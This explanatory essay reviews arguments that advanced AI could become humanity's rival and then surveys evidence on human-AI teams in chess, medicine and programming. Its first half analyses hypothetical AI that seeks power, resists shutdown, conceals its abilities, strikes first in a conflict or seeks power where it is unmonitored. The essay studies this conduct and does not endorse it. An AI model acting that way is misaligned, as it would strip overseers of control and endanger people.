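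The argument is most plausible if AI systems need the laws that protect humans for dealing with one another too. Young workers could outvote or overpower pensioners, but a government that seized pensions would make everyone else wonder whether their own savings were safe. Similarly, an AI system that owned a factory might object to any rule that let the strong take property from the weak, because a stronger AI might use that rule to take the factory.

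However, law has often protected one group's property while leaving another's open to seizure. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal, partly because they couldn't collect debts from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned. Hanson's argument relies on this kind of penalty, but the loss of trade didn't save the merchants. AI systems could distinguish themselves from people at least as easily as the Inquisition distinguished these merchants from others.

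Retirement income also doesn't help people who own nothing. If nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computing, as Restrepo predicts, people who have only their labor will depend on tax-funded support or charity. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns. Either policy would have to last as long as people needed it.

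### If AI needs nothing from people

An AI that no longer needs people might also have less reason to harm them, an argument Mohseni credits to Barnett (2024). Salib and Goldstein's table supports part of this argument, because much of the AI's reason to attack is that people might shut it down. An AI that people couldn't shut down would have no need to strike first.

An AI might still want what people own. If people's property were worth 1 unit and the AI's were worth 1,000, seizing everything would make the AI only 0.1 percent richer. It would do better to leave people alone if the fighting destroyed 5 units of its equipment, but it would come out ahead if it lost only half a unit. Growing to a million units wouldn't change either result unless it also changed how much the AI would lose. Barnett's argument therefore requires either that the AI would keep losing more than it gained by harming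 people, or that their property would be of no use to it. Mohseni assumes that the harm people can do to an AI will shrink relative to what it can produce, and finds that trade alone stops protecting people once they have lost the power to harm it and it no longer depends on them.

A more hopeful argument from biology is that powerful creatures often do better by cooperating with weaker ones, or by avoiding or ignoring them, than by destroying them. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because the monkeys' presence makes it easier to catch rodents. People could wipe out bees but protect them for their pollination. A very intelligent AI would be better than wolves at spotting such arrangements, so it might explore many of them before it considered hostility. It might also keep people around in case they proved useful later.

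Some of these arrangements would amount to domestication. A Bengal cat never has to hunt, and few people would call its life a catastrophe, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. People also ignore many species, but that is poor evidence of what happens when a stronger species wants the land.

In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, disputed the hope that a very powerful AI would spare people because it would give up little by doing so. He argued that the small sacrifice would not give the AI a reason to spare them. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest would hardly miss Earth's share. Similarly, billionaires don't normally pay a stranger's rent, even though they would hardly miss the money.

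This reply is correct, but concluding that people would die requires three more assumptions. First, the AI must not care about people even slightly, because a slight preference could be enough to make it spare them when doing so takes so few resources. Second, its goals must be open-ended, so that it still values the last billionth of the sunlight. Mohseni similarly assumes that the value an AI gets from extra resources keeps growing as it becomes more capable. Third, the AI must gain more from taking the light than it loses through human resistance, any penalty from other AI systems and giving up whatever it could have gained by keeping people alive. Similarly, a billionaire who doesn't pay a stranger's rent usually doesn't rob him either, partly because robbery is illegal and partly because he has better uses for his time.

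## The case that advanced AI becomes a rival

The usual case for expecting AI to become a rival relies on three conditions:

1. AI systems act on goals of their own.
2. Those goals require resources that people also need.
3. People can neither withhold much from AI nor do it much damage.

If AI has no goals of its own, it is a tool, and any contest is between its owners and everyone else. If its goals don't require anything people need, it has little to gain by taking what they have. An AI whose only goal was to run a radio telescope on the far side of the moon might leave the Earth alone, though it could still act against people who planned to switch it off.

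People have leverage over AI if they can withhold something it needs or harm it. In Mohseni's model, the AI neither needs people nor cares about them, so their leverage depends on how much damage they can do. Suppose people need a tenth of all resources to live as well as they did before AI. The AI would concede that tenth only if a breakdown in bargaining would make it lose more than a tenth of everything it could produce. A threat to destroy one data center in a thousand would not be enough.

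Even if all three conditions held, an AI's own goals might include people's welfare. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unlikely. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. It predicts that AI that far surpasses people in every field will pursue goals, very probably the wrong ones, and concludes that building such AI with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction.

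### Why many different goals lead to power

An AI whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess could both use more computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, help with almost any final goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a short version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Steve Omohundro made this argument about AI in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012.

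Open-ended goals give an AI the most reason to gather resources. A machine that has to make as much coffee as possible can always use another power station, while one that only has to fetch a single cup gains almost nothing from it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the idea in 2021 for agents that always make the best choice for their goals. They showed that in a wide class of environments, the best choices for most goals tend to lead to states with more power, which roughly means states from which an agent can achieve many different goals. As a simplified example, suppose an AI can let someone switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Give the four outcomes four different values, then shuffle which outcome gets which value. The highest value is equally likely to land on each outcome, so the AI does best by staying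 on in three-quarters of the shuffles. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, the figure would be 99 percent. The AI doesn't need any desire to survive, because most of the things it could want are only possible if it stays on.

The chance that a real AI avoids being switched off would be three-quarters only if developers picked its goals at random. Developers try to train AI to have particular goals, and if they reliably produced an AI that wanted to switch off when asked, the other possible goals wouldn't matter. The theorem also assumes that agents choose perfectly, which trained systems don't. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that such theorems make fairly specific assumptions about what an agent wants and what choices it faces. An AI can also avoid being switched off without taking anything from anyone.

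In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the reasoning to training. Many different goals can fit the rewards an AI received in training, because those rewards provide little information about situations that never came up. Assuming the AI learns one of the goals that fit, they proved it will probably avoid being switched off if it first faces that choice in a new situation. This makes the argument more relevant to real systems, but much still depends on which of these goals training tends to produce.

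Developers could include shutdown in training and penalize any AI that resists it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that this could backfire. Power often helps an AI do well on its task, so training might reward systems that seek power where they aren't being monitored.

Power can be useful for most goals without being worth the trouble of getting it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that neither Turner's theorem nor the other leading defenses establish it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more sympathetic to the idea. It accepts that power helps with many goals, but finds that this predicts an AI's behavior better when the AI has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A company's AI might not bother to take over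 a rival's warehouse, because doing so would be expensive and help only a little. The benefit would be much larger if it could permanently remove everyone able to interfere with it. So although the theorems are a poor basis for predicting what any particular system will do, they are a good reason not to give AI systems such opportunities.

### Why two sides might fight when both would prefer a deal

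Even if an AI wants what people have, fighting over it would destroy some of it. Goldstein (2026), in *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, uses a standard theory of war to explain why the two sides might fight anyway. He focuses on AI about as powerful as humanity, because much weaker systems would pose little risk and much stronger ones would have no reason to bargain.

In one of his examples, each side has an even chance of winning, and war destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over. If they are fighting over 100 units, the winner gets 80, so each side can expect 40 on average. Any peaceful split that gives each side more than 40 is better for both than war, such as 50 each, or 45 for people and 55 for the AI.

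If the two sides disagree about who would win, there may be no such split:

| What each side believes | People expect from war | AI expects from war | Splits both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think the chances are even | 40 | 40 | People get between 40 and 60 |
| People think the chances are even, but the AI thinks it has an 80 percent chance | 40 | 64 | None |
| People are certain they will win, but the AI thinks the chances are even | 80 | 40 | None |

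With these losses from war, no deal is possible once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 125 percent.

An AI with secret abilities might have an 80 percent chance of winning a conflict with people. It could tell them so, but they couldn't take its word, because an AI with only an even chance would have the same reason to say it. Showing them its best weapon might convince them, but would also help them prepare a defense.

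Goldstein thinks such disagreements are unusually likely between people and AI. Nobody can convert a score on an AI test into a chance of winning a war, and there are no past wars between people and AI to learn from. Biological weapons may be useless against software. People may also be overconfident, since many doubt that AI could ever be more than an obedient servant.

A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds of winning a war but one side is growing stronger. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing 100 units a year for four years. A war destroys 20 units once, and the winner takes everything else from then on. The AI has a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 90 percent chance from next year.

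If people and the AI fight now, each side can expect half of 380 units, or 190. An even split over four years would give each side 200, so both should prefer peace. But next year the AI would have a strong reason to break the agreement, because it could then expect 90 percent of 280 units, or 252, from fighting, compared with 150 from splitting the last three years evenly. People could keep at most 48 units over those three years without giving the AI a reason to fight. Even if it let them have all 100 units this year, they would end up with 148, less than the 190 they can expect from attacking now. The AI can work this out too, so it might attack first.

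Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent this kind of shift in power. Goldstein notes that rational opponents may avoid war if power shifts gradually, because they can keep adjusting the terms. He worries that AI will improve in sudden jumps, especially if it starts to improve itself. Agreeing on an off switch would be hard for a similar reason, because the AI would lose power by accepting one.

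A war between people and AI might also be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at recognizable boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, and each can spare the other's civilians in the hope that the other will do the same. AI systems might have no civilians or territory for people to spare, and people might be unable to attack their data centers without destroying the cities around them.

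Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and perhaps giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. Limiting growth is promising because people build AI and so have some control over how fast it advances, whereas Sparta feared the growing power of Athens but had no such control over it. However, Goldstein's model treats humanity as one party, and competing companies and countries may each refuse to slow down first.

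### How people could lose control without a fight

People could also lose control of society without any AI seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't function without them. The argument doesn't require AI to have goals of its own, since each system could do exactly what its owner asked.

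The process would start with ordinary business decisions. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers saves money, and a competitor that insists on human approval falls behind. Young people see little point in training for work that AI will soon do, which leaves fewer skilled people to compete with it. Pay for labor has equaled about 60 percent of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70 percent. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, businesses would lose much of their reason to make what people want.

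Governments would then depend less on their citizens, the problem Ball raised. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with oil-funded governments, which can be less responsive to the public because they don't rely on its taxes. An army of obedient machines would also remove the chance that soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd.

Culture has depended on people too. A movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm any idea could do. If AI systems created ideas and passed them to one another, an idea could spread however much it hurt people. A small example of a pattern that spreads through AI is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in a Microsoft chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring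 out the same personality in other companies' models.

Each of these changes would make the others harder to reverse. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to weaken the rules that protect human jobs, which would increase their profits further. Attempts to fix one problem could also worsen another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy food, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. If the government regulated AI-made media to protect the public, it would gain more control over what its critics could say.

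Rivalry with AI could begin while people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams might win because they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less well. Eventually, people might be comfortable but have little influence, or they might be unable to afford land and energy.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still own the machines. If AI systems owned nothing, all the income from their work would go to people, though perhaps only to a few. If they did earn wages, governments could tax them. The owners could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, and would be few enough to agree on a response. The post concludes that the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power. It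 guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either of those outcomes.

This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose control. But like Hanson's idea of living on retirement income, it is little help to people who own nothing, and the owners would still rely on governments to protect their property.

Another objection, from Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that people in these scenarios barely resist. In them, the feedback always makes things worse, and every country follows much the same path. In reality, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and film and television writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. The European Union may handle job losses better than the United States because it has stronger protections for workers.

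Jedlička is right that resistance could change the outcome, but it is most likely to succeed early. The writers could put pressure on studios because studios still needed their scripts. A strike by people whose work AI had already taken over would achieve much less.

### Could institutions slow the change down?

Some researchers expect advanced AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organizations can change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) group people by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take the obstacles to using it seriously. Many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics see the potential but expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Others see the obstacles clearly but want to preserve existing institutions as they are. Fewer people take both the potential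 and the obstacles seriously, and the paper calls this position the "missing quadrant".

Medicine shows how obstacles limit the speed of change. Suppose a drug takes three years to discover and seven years to test on patients. An AI that discovered drugs instantly would shorten the process only from ten years to seven. Kapoor and colleagues next want to ask how to make testing faster without making it less safe.

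They also question forecasts of explosive progress from AI that automates AI research. They take the possibility seriously but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they first tested leading AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. Better agents could change that result, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly.

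If they are right, rivalry is less likely to arrive suddenly. AI would depend on people for longer, and power would shift gradually enough for the two sides to renegotiate. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, goes further. It rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species, which is how people tend to imagine an AI with its own goals.

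The argument that practical obstacles will delay AI is weaker against a gradual loss of control, because many of those obstacles are people whose job is to inspect, approve or decide things. Kulveit and colleagues describe why companies and governments would want to replace those people. A delay also helps only if societies use it well. Kapoor and colleagues want to use it to reform institutions and make society more resilient, so that safety doesn't depend on alignment alone.

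### AI that cares and AI that defers

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argued in 2025, in Mohseni's summary, that AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Bensinger and colleagues quote two of his risk estimates: a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and an existential risk above 50 percent, which he gave in April 2024. The gap between these figures suggests that they are rough judgments.

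A mother's care protects her baby even though the baby can't pay or punish her. But she also decides when it goes to bed. People with an AI that cared for them in this way might be safe and happy without being in charge.

The AI might also have to care about people a great deal. Suppose it values a benefit to people nine times as much as an equal benefit to its own goal. It would still take a hectare of farmland once it could get more than nine times as much from the land as people could. Mohseni finds that an AI with insatiable goals must come ever closer to perfect alignment as it becomes more capable. Competition among AI systems might favor those that care less.

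Russell puts more weight on deference, arguing that a machine whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which is unsure what they are, "will defer to human control actions". Suppose an AI has a plan that it thinks has a 60 percent chance of doing people 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing them 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead, it can expect to do 2 units of good. If it first gives a person who knows which outcome would occur the chance to stop the plan, it can expect to do 6, because the person will stop the plan only if it would do harm. The AI therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

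The AI has less reason to ask the person if the person makes mistakes or if the AI becomes more certain that its plan is good. In this example, asking helps as long as the person is wrong less than 40 percent of the time. If the AI were 95 percent sure of its plan, asking would help only if the person was wrong less than 5 percent of the time.

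## Does a human partner still improve the result?

An AI that defers to people makes better decisions only if those people can tell when it is wrong. That ability also determines whether a person adds anything to a strong AI's work. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it. A worker's bargaining power depends on the higher standard of synergy, which requires the person and the AI together to do better than either would alone.

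### Why augmentation is easier than synergy

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and gets 70 right. An AI answers the same questions and gets 90 right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is no more likely to miss a question the AI missed than any other question. They will then both be right on 63 questions and both wrong on 3. They will disagree on the remaining 34, and the AI will be right on 27 of those.

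If the person sees the AI's answers and makes the final choice, the result depends on those 34 disagreements. A person who always accepted the AI's answer would get 27 of them right and match its score of 90. To beat the AI, the person has to pick the right answer in more than 27 of the 34, or about 79 percent. Someone who picks the right answer in 70 percent of them scores 86.8, which is much better than the 70 they would score alone but worse than the AI alone. If that 70 percent holds both when the AI is right and when it is wrong, they correct 4.9 of its errors and reject 8.1 of its right answers.

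The person can do better by overruling the AI less often. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proved that when the AI is the more accurate partner and the team keeps every answer on which the two agree, the team beats the AI if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling it. Someone who overruled the AI only five times, and was right in four of them, would raise the score to 93.

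Overruling the AI is harder when the person makes the same mistakes. For example, a faint fracture might fool both. The next table keeps the scores at 70 and 90 but changes how many questions both get wrong.

| Questions both get wrong | Disagreements | Share the person must get right to match the AI | Best possible team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 75% | 100 |
| 3 (independent errors) | 34 | 79% | 97 |
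| 8 | 24 | 92% | 92 |
| 10 | 20 | 100% | 90 |

In the last row, the person also gets wrong every question the AI gets wrong, so the pair can't be more accurate than the AI alone, however carefully they work together. A less accurate person can be more useful if they make their mistakes on different questions from the AI.

### What hundreds of experiments found

In most published experiments, people working with AI do better than people alone, but not better than the stronger of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. Some tested several versions of a task or team, giving 370 results in all.

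The comparison across such different tasks uses Hedges' g. This is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a slight correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of about 5 points.

People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64, or 6.4 points on that test. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of -0.23, or 2.3 points. Choosing the better partner after seeing the scores may exaggerate this shortfall a little, since a lucky score is more likely to be the higher one.

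The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people alone beat the AI alone, the team beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the team fell short of it, with a g of -0.54. One research group found both patterns using the same experimental design and equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
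| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This would explain why the bird-watchers gained from advice less accurate than their own judgment, while people looking at hotel reviews did not get the full benefit of advice more accurate than theirs.

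Most of these experiments used older AI systems that sort things into categories, rather than chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, covers generative AI and uses AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone, with a g of 0.53. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, the team again did worse than the better of the two working alone, with a g of -0.35.

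The two analyses share hardly any studies, so their agreement is meaningful. The difference between their figures doesn't establish that teams are getting worse, because the margins of error overlap and leaving out eight unusual experiments changes the newer figure from -0.35 to -0.20.

*AutoAnalysis* also acknowledges limits. Fewer than a tenth of its results bear on synergy, and the experiments behind them may be unusual. The averages mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, and results vary so much between experiments that an average is a poor guide to any particular job. Smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI, which can be a sign that disappointing small studies went unpublished. The agents can also make mistakes. The researchers and an AI model from a different company both checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The model agreed with 83 percent of the decisions about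 which full papers to include and found no errors in the numbers it checked.

### Dividing the work

A team can avoid many disagreements by giving each partner different work. Suppose 80 of the 100 X-rays are routine and 20 are unusual. The AI gets 79 of the routine ones and 11 of the unusual ones right, which still makes 90. The person gets 55 of the routine ones and 15 of the unusual ones right, which makes 70. If the AI handles the routine ones and the person handles the unusual ones, together they get 94 right.

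In the newer analysis, teams that divided the labor had higher augmentation and synergy than teams that didn't. But the studies differed in other ways, so dividing the labor may not have caused the improvement. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to settle the matter.

Creative work may be easier to divide than decisions. In the 2024 analysis, teams that had to choose from a fixed set of options did worse than the better partner alone, with a g of -0.27. Teams that created something, such as text or images, had a g of 0.19, but there were so few results that the true figure could be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person can supply the idea for a picture while the AI fills in the routine detail. With most decisions, both partners do the whole job, and then one has to defer to the other.

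Dividing the work requires someone to know in advance which X-rays are unusual. If the AI improves enough to get 16 of the 20 unusual cases right, the team would do better to give it all 100 X-rays.

### How people stopped helping chess computers

Chess has already gone through this change. In 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult computers. In 2005, two American amateurs who were good at using chess software won a freestyle tournament, beating grandmasters who also had computers.

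People could still help chess programs after computers had overtaken human players. They often did so by deciding which program to trust when several disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024). Someone who knew each program's weaknesses could do this without being able to beat any of them. This is an exception to the pattern in the experiments, where teams usually did worse than the AI alone once the AI was stronger than the person, but it fits Campagner and colleagues' rule.

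The advantage may have been modest even then. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, an analysis from about 2013, compared 850 performances by freestyle teams with about as many by computers playing alone, all from 2005 to 2008. It used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. The teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the move Stockfish ranked best, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers' mistakes.

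In a 2017 freestyle chess tournament, a program playing alone came first and the best human-computer team came third, though one tournament is weak evidence. In about 2018, ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argued that people and programs still researched openings together in correspondence chess, where players may take days over a move. But the article was praising a database of such games, so it was not a neutral assessment.

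By 2024, Marginal Revolution was reporting that chess engines had for years been too strong for human help to make sense. Choosing between programs had become useful again because the best ones now worked on different principles, but a program, not a person, made the choice. Researchers had combined up to ten AI systems, starting with DeepMind's AlphaZero, so that when one got stuck another could take over. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

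The amateurs won in 2005, and by 2017 a program playing alone could finish ahead of every team. Other kinds of work may not change at the same pace. Chess has a goal fixed by its rules, a clear result for every game, and programs that can practice against themselves millions of times, all of which medicine lacks.

### Doctors and diagnostic AI

In early trials, doctors gained disappointingly little from using chatbots. In a randomized trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for those who had only conventional references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional references.

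Campagner and colleagues looked more closely at how doctors used AI advice in seven clinical studies. In each study, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision.

| What the doctors assessed | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk in the colon | 73% | 83% | 78% |
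| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Growths in the colon and rectum | 77% | 73% | 80% |

Doctors working with the AI were more accurate than either alone in the last three studies, where doctors were slightly more accurate than the AI. They were less accurate than the AI alone in all four studies where the AI was more accurate than doctors. The difference lay in how often doctors were right when they stuck to their own diagnosis against the AI's advice. With the knee scans, they were right 202 of the 440 times they did this (46%), compared with 954 of 1,205 times (79%) with the growths in the colon and rectum.

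Five of the seven studies, including all four in which the team fell short, used simulated AI rather than a working system. The largest gain came from the smallest study, which used only 12 X-ray images. The pattern still agrees well with the larger analyses.

The gap between AI and doctors has since become much wider on some tests. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented MAI-DxO, a system that asks questions, orders tests and reaches a diagnosis step by step. In Microsoft AI's own test, it correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right in 22 percent without references and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches, according to Park (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. On a set of emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80 percent and doctors scored 47 percent.

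Those results compare AI with doctors but include no score for doctors using MAI-DxO, so they don't show how well the two would do together. If the AI and a doctor with references made independent errors on the difficult cases, only the AI would be right in about 53 percent of cases and only the doctor in about 6 percent. If the doctor always chose the right answer when either had it, the team would reach 89 percent. But to beat the AI alone, the doctor would have to choose correctly in about 90 percent of the cases where only one of them was right.

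MAI-DxO also checks its own diagnoses for faults, which is part of what a human partner might do. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), a single language model plays five doctors, one of whom challenges the others' diagnosis. In one case, a patient had weak legs and bleeding gums, had lost teeth and had been falling for months. An ordinary model, GPT-5, looked for nerve problems and never found the cause. MAI-DxO found that the patient had had stomach surgery and rarely ate fruit, tested for vitamin C and diagnosed scurvy.

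The comparison probably makes doctors look worse than they are in practice. Park relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that the doctors in the study were generalists, whereas hospitals usually give such cases to specialists or teams. An earlier version of the study put doctors at a greater disadvantage by barring all of them from using search engines or asking colleagues. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, on a study with real patients. A trial that compared doctors with MAI-DxO, doctors without it and MAI-DxO alone would give much better evidence of whether the partnership improves diagnosis.

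### Programmers and coding tools

Programmers have been among the heaviest users of AI, but measuring what they gain from it has been hard. In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. According to the blogger Philipp Dubach, they took 19 percent longer with AI, although they believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The margin of error ran from 2 to 39 percent longer.

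That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, and the new ones took 4 percent less. Both margins of error included the possibility that AI made no difference.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. More developers were now refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off others. Some developers ran several agents at once, or did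 something else while an agent worked, and couldn't say how long a task had taken them.

The 2025 trial remains useful as evidence that self-reports can be unreliable, because the developers in it thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But it isn't good evidence that AI still slows programmers down.

Both trials tested augmentation by comparing developers with and without AI. Neither had an agent do the whole task alone, so they can't show whether the developer improved the agent's work. That question matters more as agents take on longer tasks. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has concentrated on making agents independent and neglected how well they work with people. It calls on researchers to measure whether an agent understands what the user wants, whether the user can check its work and steer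 it, and whether it adapts.

Studies of code review suggest what people contribute. Before new code goes into a project, a reviewer usually reads it and suggests changes. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 95 percent of comments by AI reviewers were about defects or improvements to the code. Human reviewers also asked for explanations, discussed testing and passed on knowledge. Code grew longer and more complex after projects adopted AI suggestions than after they adopted human ones. These findings suggest it is sensible for AI to look for defects and for people to consider whether a change suits the project. They don't show that the finished software worked better. People may also become worse reviewers if they stop understanding the code, a risk discussed in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026).

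### Learning when to overrule an AI

People might become better partners if they could find out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study gave people about 30 questions in a single session, with no practice, and never told them the right answers. They had little chance to learn, for instance, that the AI was good with sparrows but bad with gulls.

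Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each question. Teams in those conditions had an average synergy of 0.12, compared with -0.17 for the others, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, synergy averaged 0.30 with feedback and -0.31 without it. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so explanations may be most useful to people who have seen how often they are wrong.

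This evidence is promising but limited. Only 24 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations, and no study assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may account for the difference. In three studies that recorded every answer, people learned to follow the AI when it was better than they were, as long as they had useful information to learn from. Following a better AI brings the team closer to the AI's level, but to exceed that level, people also have to learn where the AI fails.

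Many jobs provide poor feedback. A radiologist, for example, may not hear for months whether a shadow was cancer. Berger and colleagues expect delayed or unreliable feedback to help less. AI systems also change, so someone who has learned a model's weaknesses may have to start again after an update.

Developers could help by making an AI's uncertainty visible. Campagner and colleagues recommend that systems flag uncertain cases or offer alternative diagnoses, rather than give a single answer. A doctor with time to examine only 10 of 100 scans closely could then choose the 10 where a second opinion is most likely to matter. This works only if the AI's estimates of its own uncertainty are reliable, and Margondai and colleagues think that people are still better than language models at judging when they are unsure.

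### What accuracy tests leave out

An accuracy test can't measure the value of choosing the right question, because the researchers have already chosen it. In the X-ray example, someone decided that the patient needed an X-ray, that fractures were the thing to look for, and that a missed fracture counted as much as a false alarm. A patient may also care more about walking to work than about the exact diagnosis, and a person who knows this can improve the treatment even if the diagnosis stays the same.

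In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that synergy is too narrow to be the main test of a partnership. It compares the team only with its own members, so a team of two poor diagnosticians could pass the test and still diagnose poorly. A better average can hide worse results for some groups of patients. Researchers can calculate synergy only once they know the right answers, which doesn't help a doctor who has to decide now. Synergy also doesn't measure whether anyone is accountable for the decision.

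A human partner can also add more work than the improvement justifies. Suppose a person raises the AI's score from 90 to 92 correct answers out of 100 by spending ten minutes on each case. That is nearly 17 hours of work for two more correct answers. The time would be well spent if the errors were missed cancers, but not if they were misfiled invoices. Ferrario and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the effort a team requires along with its gain in accuracy.

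These objections are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't show that people make a stronger AI more accurate. A doctor who signs every diagnosis gives patients someone to hold responsible, but if she overrules the AI when it is right, her patients get worse diagnoses.

Time saved is also an incomplete measure. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they were creating with AI, rather than how much faster they were working. The two can differ because people choose different tasks when they have AI. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of her data that would have taken a week by hand. She hasn't saved a week, because she would never have built it by hand, but the display may still be worth having. She contributed the judgment that it was worth having, which a test with a fixed task would not measure.

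Margondai and colleagues expect human work to shift toward specifying what AI should do, checking the results and overseeing the systems. They see this shift in experiments but find little sign of it so far in data on jobs. The shift could also leave work for fewer people, because one person can choose the goals for many agents. A human partner might therefore remain essential to the result even if most of the people who used to do the work were no longer needed.

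## Should people keep the decision when the AI decides better?

Even if people no longer improve an AI's decisions, they could insist on making those decisions themselves. Whether they should depends on their values, how much they already leave to AI, and how relying on it affects them.

### How much people leave to AI

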